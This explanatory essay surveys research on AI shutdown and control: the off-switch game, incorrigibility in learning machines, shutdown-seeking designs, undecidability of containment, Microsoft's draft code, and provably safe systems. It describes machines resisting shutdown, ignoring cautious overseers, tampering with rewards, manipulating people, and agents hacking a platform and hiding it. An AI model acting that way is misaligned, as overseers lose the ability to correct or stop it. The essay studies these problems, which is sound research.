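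The value of max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot waits because the human's decision gives it information about what is good for her, so it doesn't need to value obedience.

For example, suppose U is +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. Waiting for a perfect human is worth 10*p*, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. At *p* = 0.6, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

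People make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e*, which simplifies to 10(*p* − *e*). When *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10, which is at least as good as switching off, so waiting is better only if 10(*p* − *e*) is greater than 20*p* − 10, which simplifies to *e* being less than 1 − *p*.

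| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

If the human wrongly approves a bad action, the result is no worse than if the robot had acted without asking, but if she wrongly stops a good action, the robot would have done better not to ask. So a human who approves everything gives the robot no reason to bypass her, though she offers no protection. A cautious human who often stops good actions gives a confident robot a reason to ignore her. This is a problem for safety because overseers of a dangerous machine would want to err on the side of caution.

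Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed specific mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls those forms typically unrealistic and extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality. The robot's choice then depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases in which the human and the robot do not see everything. Even a human who reasons perfectly can stop a good action if she lacks information that the robot has. Unless the robot can share what it knows and she has grounds to believe it, waiting for her decision can again mean losing a good action.

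### A machine that is confident, or mistaken

In the worked example, the benefit of waiting for a perfect human is 10(1 − *p*), which is 4 when the robot is 60 per cent sure and 0.1 when it is 99 per cent sure. As the robot learns what people want, it gains less from asking them. A superintelligence that had studied people for years might well be 99.9 per cent sure. It would then stop deferring to anyone who made the wrong choice more than once in a thousand decisions, as probably everyone does.

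If the machine's confidence is justified, people may be better off when it ignores them, though they will no longer control it. But a machine can know exactly what people value and still be wrong about the facts. It may therefore still need an off switch, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that readers might expect such a machine always to do what the human wanted. The grid AI may know that residents do not want a fire but not that a power line is damaged. A confident machine has the same reason to ignore people whether it is right or wrong. The off-switch game therefore supports deference while a machine is still learning, but gives no assurance that the deference will last.

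Programmers can also make a machine overconfident by mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a machine can lose its incentive to follow shutdown commands if its programmers make errors in the set of possible goals they give it. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory in which a machine learns what a person values by interacting with them. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being good, but a programming error makes the machine put the chance at 99 per cent. The human is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it acts, although acting is actually worth 2 and waiting 5.5.

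If the programmers leave the true goal off the machine's list of possible goals, the machine gives that goal a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence will raise it. Soares and colleagues made a similar objection in 2015. They imagined a machine designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The machine might try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

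Carey accepts that a machine which learns people's values has a reason to obey a shutdown command, provided that the command gives it useful information, but objects that this argument relies on too much of the machine being correct. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends only on one small, verified component, but describes difficulties with simple ways to provide such a guarantee.

A machine with sound beliefs may still learn too little from watching people. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), this problem arises when the same action is a best choice under two different goals. Suppose a grid engineer restores power to a hospital first. The AI initially assigns equal probability to her wanting to protect patients and her wanting to protect the largest customers. If she cares about patients, she will always choose the hospital. If she cares about large customers, the hospital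 and a steelworks are equally good, so she will choose the hospital half the time. Seeing her choose the hospital therefore raises the probability that she cares about patients from one half to only two thirds, even if she never makes a mistake.

The paper proposes that the person choose actions partly for what they will teach the machine, and that the machine interpret them that way. The engineer might restore power to a small clinic, which would make sense only if she cared about patients. This depends on her knowing which goals the machine is considering, and she is unlikely to know that if the machine's designers got the list of goals wrong.

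### Changing what the machine prefers

Another approach is to change the structure of the machine's preferences, so that its deference does not depend on being unsure. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent their own shutdown, even when they have to give something up to do so. One condition is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

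Human preferences may be incomplete. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference, and an extra £100 a year in law might not settle it. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra money would decide the matter. Thornley proposes giving machines a similar lack of preference between any two outcomes in which they shut down at different times, while keeping their preferences complete when the shutdown time is the same. The grid AI would rather prevent six outages by Friday than five by Friday, but it would have no preference between preventing five by Friday and fifty by the end of next month.

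Suppose this AI could block its shutdown button. Doing so would leave it less time for the grid, so whether it stopped on Friday or next month, it would have prevented slightly fewer outages by then. Blocking the button would make it more likely to run for longer, but it does not prefer running for longer. If it also avoids any plan that does worse than another for every possible shutdown time, it will leave the button alone.

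The argument assumes that blocking the button takes the machine at least some effort, which seems fair for most machines. It is much less certain that training could produce these preferences in a very capable system, or that they would last. The proposal also does less than Soares and colleagues wanted, because a machine with these preferences would have no reason to spend effort repairing a broken button unless the repair was part of its job.

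Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, propose a machine whose only final goal is to shut down. People would get it to do useful work by letting it shut down once it finished a task. If it worked out how to escape human control, it would use that ability to shut itself down, which would alert people to what it could do.

The main worry about a machine that wants to be switched off is that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, possibly by threatening or causing harm. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious, and that a machine with access to its own off button would press it. But people can get work from the machine only by withholding shutdown, which also gives it a reason to manipulate them. The proposal therefore looks most useful as an alarm during testing and less useful for a machine that has to run a power grid for years.

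*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general reason why a single reward is not enough. It considers a class of situations in which a machine can either shut down, and get a reward of 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. Suppose the normal maximum is 1 per step and each step's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. The machine can get a total of at most 10 without tampering, and 0 by shutting down. If it tampers, it gets nothing on that step but more than 2 on every later step, for a total of more than 18.

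The paper proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of the 2015 conditions in every situation in the class. This does not rule out a reward that works for a particular machine with no opportunity to tamper. The paper proposes splitting the machine's values into separate parts and ranking them strictly, with deference to people above success at the task, so that in principle no amount of extra success could justify resisting.

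*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also separates the off switch from the rest of the machine's values. It builds on computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that machines should care for people as a mother cares for her child. The paper studies how a machine could learn such care and keep it through further training, but leaves the switch outside the part that learns. This resembles Carey's preference for a small component that people can check, since a mistake in what the machine has learned about care would not automatically affect the switch.

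Researchers also disagree about what a good solution would do. Soares and colleagues noted that it is hard even to define shutting down. If a machine abandons its heavy equipment while constructing a building, people nearby could be hurt, but if it first takes apart everything it has built, it may need to keep running for days. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore requires only that machines respond properly to shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It also drops Thornley's condition that a machine must never try to bring about its own shutdown, because people might want a machine to encourage them to shut it down if continuing would lead to catastrophe. This more flexible version is probably closer to what an operator would want from the grid AI, but someone has to specify the circumstances, and a mistake could leave the machine running when people need it to stop.

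### Microsoft's rule against resisting shutdown

Companies have begun to write the requirement down before theorists have solved the problem. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which covers the models the company builds itself. Gibson (2026) explains in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the models must not resist when authorised people correct them, modify them or shut them down completely. They must not use deception or collusion to evade human oversight, and any other AI systems they delegate work to must also obey shutdown instructions. These rules cover much of the same ground as the 2015 conditions. They include the condition about other machines, which the compensation scheme that Soares and colleagues analysed could not meet.

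*Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the code would also treat any breach as a failure, in response to concerns that AI can go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the company would use the code to train its models after a six-week public consultation. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done. Suleyman called the incident "a warning shot".

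A written rule records what Microsoft wants its models to do, but a guarantee would require a sound argument that they will do it, even in situations nobody thought of during training. Microsoft can count a breach as a failure only if it notices the breach, and a model that resisted shutdown only when it was sure to succeed might never commit one in training. But the theorems do not show that the training will fail, because they concern machines that consistently maximise a score. Today's models learn largely from human writing and from feedback on their answers, and may not work that way.

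In tests of whether current models accept shutdown, some models have interfered in some simulated tasks. Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct doesn't guarantee that a model will accept shutdown, but it can help by giving testers a standard and outsiders something to hold Microsoft to. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes the draft as calling the task of containing, controlling and aligning superintelligent systems "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". A company can also stop a model from outside, as OpenAI's halt system is meant to do. This works even if the model hasn't learned any rule, as long as it can't interfere with the system that stops it.

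## Proofs and arguments that control is impossible (2020–2022)

An off switch matters less if engineers can inspect every AI system before running it and block the dangerous ones. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued that no inspection procedure can do this perfectly, because it would have to solve a problem that Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

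### The halting problem and the harm detector

Some programs finish and others run for ever, and it can be very hard to tell which are which. Consider a program that works through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It finishes only if such a number exists, so knowing whether it finishes would settle Goldbach's conjecture that there is no such number. Running the program and waiting is not a reliable method, because a program that has not stopped after a year might still stop tomorrow.

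The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could use it inside a new program that reads the text of any program and works out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. The new program then does the opposite, running for ever if the answer is "finishes" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". When the new program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts for it, so the procedure is wrong either way. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question like this undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

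Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to harm. They imagined a detector that takes any program and its input and always reports correctly whether running the program would harm people. Their proof that nobody can build one has three steps:

1. Take any calculation at all. Write a program that carries out the calculation and then, if the calculation finishes, does something harmful. On the city power grid, it might cut off every hospital.
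2. The calculation cannot hurt anyone by itself, because it has no effect outside the computer. The program therefore does harm if the calculation finishes, and does none if the calculation runs for ever.
3. Ask the detector whether the program is harmful. "Yes" means that the calculation finishes and "no" means that it doesn't. The detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

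To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that it could run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it could take at least one harmful action. They concluded that "total containment" is impossible in principle, where containment means stopping the machine whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. The proof therefore does not apply to Bostrom's boxing, which restricts a machine whether or not anyone can predict what it would do. They object to complete isolation for the familiar reason that it wastes the machine's benefits.

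The proof doesn't depend on the program being intelligent, so it also applies to phone apps and to harmful programs a few lines long. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day with good reason to feel safe. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, whose behaviour would be harder to make assumptions about. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

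They also argued that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". This argument relies on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. If superintelligence is such a property, no procedure can recognise it in every case.

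Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on a program's answers, not on how it reaches them. For example, anyone can check whether a machine has exactly 20 internal states by counting them. Speed also falls outside the theorem, since two programs can give identical answers at very different speeds. Fox thinks people would hesitate to call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year over every reply. If intelligence depends partly on speed, Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a procedure could recognise it.

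Fox's argument leaves the question open, because properties that involve speed can be undecidable too. People can recognise a chess champion without a procedure that works on every possible mind, and testers can likewise judge a machine by giving it hard problems. They may miss a machine that hides its abilities, but that is a problem of deception, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

Fox makes a similar point about containment, but still suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because Yudkowsky persuaded some gatekeepers in role-played trials to release him. Those trials are evidence about how easily people can be persuaded, which has no bearing on what an algorithm can decide.

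### What a cautious checker can do

*We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release for the 2021 paper, said that the researchers had shown control to be impossible. But the theorem rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), pointed out that engineers need to know about particular programs. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

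One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now illustrates this. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among simple machines with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, no one had managed to show whether about 40 of the machines with five states would stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checked proof that settled all of these cases.

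A checker can also avoid the theorem if its designers accept that it will sometimes refuse a harmless program. In a toy version of the city grid, the only possible harm is leaving a hospital without power, and a hospital can lose power only if a program gives the command to disconnect it. Programs cannot write new commands while they run. One checker, the timer, simulates each program for up to 1,000 steps. It allows programs that finish within that limit without disconnecting a hospital and refuses the rest. Another checker, the reader, searches each program's text and refuses any that contains the command.

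| Program | Harmful? | Timer | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two meter readings and stops | No | Allows | Allows |
| Does a short sum, then disconnects a hospital for the night | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Runs for ever, with a command to disconnect a hospital that it never reaches | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| Forecasts tomorrow's demand in a million steps | No | Refuses | Allows |
| Balances supply and demand without ever stopping | No | Refuses | Allows |
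| Moves a hospital from a failing line to a sound one, disconnecting it for an instant | No | Refuses | Refuses |

Both checkers always reach a verdict, and neither ever allows a harmful program. They don't solve the halting problem, because a refusal does not reveal whether the program would have finished or done harm. The theorem implies that any such checker must refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it refused only a finite number, the designers could add them to a list of exceptions and have a perfect checker, which the theorem rules out.

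The theorem does not establish how much we lose through those refusals. We lose nothing by refusing the program that runs for ever. The timer refuses almost everything a grid needs, but the reader refuses only the emergency repair, which an engineer could do by hand. On a real grid, a hospital can lose power in many ways that involve no such command, and the reader's designers would have to find and describe them all. That is a serious problem, but it has little to do with computability.

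Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A computer with 10 bits of memory has only 1,024 possible states. If it receives no new input and has not stopped after 1,024 steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself for ever. In principle, then, someone could always find out whether a program on a real computer will finish. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that this soon becomes impractical. They suggest about 2⁸⁰ steps as a manageable limit, though even that would take a million computers 38 years if each checked a billion steps a second. For a computer with one megabit of memory, a tiny amount by modern standards, the number of possible states has more than 300,000 digits.

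Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts whose properties are already known. A standard neural network carries out a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always finishes, however many layers it has. A second program, the checker, can evaluate each answer before it leaves the system and replace any bad one with a harmless stock reply. This works even if the network is untrustworthy, as long as the checker is right. The system becomes less useful as the checker rejects more answers, and somebody has to write a checker that evaluates answers by what people value.

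An agent raises a further difficulty because it runs its network repeatedly in a loop that may never end. A judge that approves each output separately may also miss their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps. Their published version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). But they acknowledge that knowing a system will halt only makes it possible to determine whether it is aligned, and it may turn out not to be.

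Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the idea of restricting programs. They argued that it works for tasks such as scheduling trains but is no use for a superintelligence, which would need general programs and information about the whole world to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER answers that these problems are not arbitrary, and that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. People can in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but some of what they do is still predictable.

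CSER is right about the logic, but commercial AI has moved in the direction that worried Alfonseca and colleagues. Agents now routinely write and run new programs, which is close to what CSER hoped designers would avoid. CSER also warns that a complex program can be very hard to predict in practice, even when no theorem rules out predicting it.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate detector could have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". So the dispute is about how low the error rate must be and how to measure it, which is a matter for testing and statistics.

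Researchers still make similar claims. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, use undecidability to argue that perfect alignment is unattainable. They propose "managed misalignment", in which AI systems with different aims keep one another in check. In their experiment, AI models held ten ethical debates while a person or other models tried to change their opinions. Openly available models shifted their opinions much more often than commercial ones, but the experiment doesn't show that a mixture of models would stop a powerful system from dominating. Even if perfect alignment is impossible, an imperfectly aligned system might be safe enough.

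### Yampolskiy's case against control

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader case in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He criticizes researchers for assuming that the control problem has a solution although nobody has shown that it does. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, but he concentrates on the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He thinks only complete safety is enough, because a single failure could destroy humanity.

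Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!":

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
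- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy claims to prove that none of these can guarantee both safety and control. His argument against explicit control is a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". If a machine is given the order "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying. He concludes that the machine is not under control in either case.

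The paradox shows that no machine can follow every order a person could put into words. People can't either, and a soldier whose officer shouts "Disobey!" is not out of control as a result. If control means being able to direct, correct and stop a machine, then a machine that rejects the order as meaningless can still be under control, because it can accept every order that makes sense, including an order to stop. The paradox also gives no reason to think that anyone would be hurt. The example of the car that stops dead on a motorway, which doesn't rely on a paradox, is a much better argument against explicit control.

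Yampolskiy's case against delegated control includes an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He argues that these improved people might be so different from us that serving them would amount to replacing us, and that they might even conclude that humanity should die out. This is a serious objection to applying such a procedure quickly and without limits, but it is not a proof, because present people might, on reflection, want to change slowly or not at all, and the machine would then have to respect that.

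Yampolskiy also argues that people are neither in control nor safe as long as a superintelligence has different values from theirs. People do lose control if the machine makes all the decisions, but whether they are in danger depends on how its values differ from theirs. Yampolskiy says elsewhere in the paper that losing control to AI need not mean existential risk.

He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the extremes, each giving up some safety for control or some control for safety. He writes, "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." The accompanying graph sketches how he expects control to fall as capability rises, and contains no measurements. He also accepts that people could trade some capability for control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial and carry only a limited risk, an outcome many control researchers would welcome.

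Yampolskiy accepts in theory the objection that engineers can choose a design they are able to verify, but he doubts that they will. A large machine-learning conference might have 10,000 people at the main event and 100 at its safety workshop, so he puts the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first general AI at about 1 per cent. If they were ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance would still be only about 9 per cent. In the other 91 per cent of cases, he argues, people would face an arbitrary AI, and Rice's theorem would apply.

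Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build what, since a few well-funded companies do most of the development. A system not designed for safety is still one particular program, so Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from learning about it. But Yampolskiy is right that a safe design does not help if nobody uses it, and the leading companies have not chosen their designs to be easy to verify.

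Much of the paper consists of results from other fields, which Yampolskiy mainly quotes and admits he had to cherry-pick. They include Arrow's theorem that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and the difficulty of making sure that a message from aliens is harmless. These results are analogies. Arrow's theorem is a reason to doubt that a machine could combine everyone's wishes flawlessly, but countries still hold elections.

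One of the more relevant results is the law of requisite variety, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's rule that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. This makes it hard for people to steer a superintelligence in detail. It is less of an obstacle to stopping one, because a single response can deal with many different faults, as a circuit breaker does.

The expert opinions Yampolskiy quotes don't prove much either. He quotes Yudkowsky saying both that the problem looks solvable given 200 years and no penalty for failure, and that building a friendly AI is impossible. He also quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that by "impossible" he has only ever meant that he can't see a way to do it. The paper gives good reasons to doubt that control could ever be complete, but it does not show how much control people could have.

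### Two meanings of "intelligence"

A separate dispute is whether a superintelligence outside human control would be dangerous at all. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual argument that it would be to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. If they are right, the argument fails because it shifts between two meanings of one word, as does "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark."

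In the premise about losing control, Müller and Cannon take "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, the kind people have but much more of it. This includes being able to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. In the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and a general, who has to keep deciding which battles matter and may choose to lose one.

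Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. According to the usual argument, it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, yet it would never consider that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why its thinking would stop there. If it can think beyond the board, it should be able to question its goal. If it can't, it is like existing Go programs, which play better than any person but aren't dangerous.

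The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but expects that it would rarely change them because, as in the argument for instrumental convergence, a machine evaluates any new goal by the goal it already has. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would make fewer if it switched to preserving ecosystems, so it doesn't switch.

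He allows for exceptions. The machine would adopt the new goal if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise and offered to maintain a mountain of them in return, but even then it would be acting for the sake of paperclips.

Häggström gives a similar answer about the Go program. It can consider the thought that killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the thought is false, and a very intelligent machine should reject it as it would any other false claim. If "bad" means "causing suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

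This reply would fail if moral knowledge could change a machine's goals. Häggström thinks that would require three things to be true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be one in eight. A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would then fall to 8.75 per cent, provided that the true morality favours human survival, which it might not. If pleasure were all that mattered, for example, a moral machine might have reason to replace people with something that feels more of it.

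Häggström shows that the argument can use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, so Müller and Cannon have not refuted it. But he admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. No definition of intelligence can settle whether the systems that companies build will have such a goal, because that depends on how the companies train them.

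Müller and Cannon also accept that they may be wrong, and that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly. Even if they are right, a machine that reflects on its goals might drop the ones it was given, for reasons its makers could not follow, and although it might then be kinder, it would be harder to control.

### Provably safe systems

Some researchers hope to use mathematical proof to control a superintelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a simple, reliable program can check one with little computation. People could therefore accept a proof from a machine they don't trust.

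Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a precise specification, and secure hardware runs it only if the proof is valid. The proposal would extend this to physical equipment, so that a drone would fly or a DNA synthesiser would operate only with a proof that the action was safe. It would start with nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and the chips that run AI.

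A program's makers must supply a proof that it is safe, and the hardware only checks the proof. The halting problem does not rule this out, because the hardware never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Like the timer and the reader, the hardware will reject many harmless programs. How much usefulness is lost depends on how many valuable programs have proofs that somebody can find.

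Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, producing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. They expect neural networks to discover methods and proofs but generally not to be the finished product, because their inner workings are too messy to verify easily. People have already verified some complex software, including seL4, the core of an operating system, though it took enormous effort.

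In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, set out a more general framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee therefore depends on the model being accurate. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Yampolskiy quotes, gave a similar warning when he told users of a program that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". An AI for the city grid, for example, might come with a proof that no hospital will lose power as long as the lines behave as the model predicts. If a storm damaged a line in a way the model leaves out, the proof would still be valid, but a hospital could still lose power.

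Tegmark and Omohundro were encouraged that AI systems proved 82.6 per cent of the theorems in one standard collection in 2022, up from 56.5 per cent in 2020. By December 2026, machines have become far better at finding proofs. Williams reported that mathematicians have used proof-checking programs to confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, although people cannot yet follow it. Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind this kind of trust, in a proof that programs have checked but people do not understand.

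The rest of the plan has advanced much less. The most capable systems are still neural networks without a proof of safety, and there is no worldwide standard for hardware that would require one. Specifications are the hardest part, because nobody has stated in mathematical terms what it would mean for a superintelligence to do no serious harm. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with clearer requirements, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and leaving ones such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

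## What "safe" has been taken to mean (2006–2026)

Engineers have built safe bridges, boilers and aircraft without a mathematical definition of serious harm, so their working idea of safety is a sensible starting point for what "safe" could mean for a superintelligence.

### Risk and uncertainty

That idea rests on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Hansson's example of risk in *Safe Design* (2006) is betting at roulette, where the player knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The example of uncertainty is choosing between two dinner parties, where the guest doesn't know the probabilities and may not have thought of all the outcomes.

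Hansson argues that safe design has to deal with both. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and an analysis that puts the cost of lifeboats at over a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. It might put the chance of sinking at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake, and the ship would then have a one in a hundred chance of sinking, the overall chance is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. Hansson would add that the one in a thousand is itself a guess. He finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility of its own error.

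In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) listed 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They argued that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain why engineers use the principles.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied the same ideas to systems that learn from data. He defines safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm, which can include a wrong diagnosis but not a badly compressed video. Varshney points out that the usual way of training a model, minimising its average error on a set of examples, deals with risk but ignores uncertainty. The examples may come from a different population than the one the model will be used on, or may leave out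 rare situations. A low average error over millions of cases also offers little reassurance when a hospital will use the model on only a handful of patients.

### Engineering strategies and a machine cleverer than its inspectors

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of guarding against it, as when airship builders avoid hydrogen. In machine learning, Varshney's equivalents are using models that people can read and excluding data that have no causal connection with the outcome. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) adds that explaining a complicated model after training doesn't count, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. By that standard, a superintelligence built like today's leading models would not be inherently safe.

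Intelligence has no harmless substitute, because the ability to plan that people want from a superintelligence also makes it dangerous. Engineers can still leave out particular things, such as a connection to the hospital switches on the city grid, and an inspector can check that the cable is missing without understanding how the machine thinks.

A safety reserve is spare strength. Engineers who use a safety factor of 2 design a bridge to carry twice the heaviest load they expect. Varshney expresses this mathematically. Let θ stand for the unknown conditions in which people will use a model *h*, let R(*h*, θ) be its error rate in those conditions, and let R\*(θ) be the lowest error rate achievable by someone who knew the conditions in advance. Designers choose the model whose worst ratio R(*h*, θ)/R\*(θ) is smallest. Suppose the best achievable error rates for a forecasting model are 2 per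 cent in calm weather and 10 per cent in storms. A model with rates of 4 and 12 per cent has a worst ratio of 2, while one with rates of 3 and 14 per cent has a worst ratio of 1.5. The designers would choose the second, although its average error is higher if calm and stormy days are equally common.

This requires a list of the conditions the model might face, and a superintelligence could create conditions that nobody had listed. Reserves also work best against forces that have no aims, such as wind on a bridge, whereas a hostile superintelligence would look for the weakest point.

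A system fails safely if it does no harm when it stops working. Hansson's examples include the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep. A learning system can do something similar by declining to answer when it isn't confident and leaving the decision to a person. Varshney warns that its confidence is unreliable in cases unlike any it trained on, so he would send rare cases to a person however confident the system is. A person may be unable to decide the cases that a superintelligence hands over. Stopping the superintelligence is safe only if the shutdown mechanism works without its cooperation and people can manage without it for a while.

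Procedural safeguards include audits, operator training, and publishing code and data so that outsiders can look for hazards. Auditors may not be able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning, but they can still check how the company runs it, for instance who is allowed to change the system and when someone last tested the off switch.

Hansson also recommends several independent barriers. The builders of the *Titanic* divided its hull into sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger, but provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Suppose a machine has three barriers, each of which fails once in a thousand attempts. If they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a billion attempts. But if a shared weakness defeats all of them once in 10,000 attempts, they will fail together at least that often.

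This is already a problem with ordinary software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions won't all fail at once. A NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that experiments cannot justify assuming that the versions fail independently at the extreme levels of reliability life-critical systems need. A superintelligence trying to get past three barriers would have good reason to search for a weakness they share.

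The most reliable measures are therefore those people can check without understanding the machine, such as keeping it disconnected from outside systems and controlling its power supply. These measures limit what a superintelligence can do but don't make its motives any less uncertain.

### Definitions written for AI

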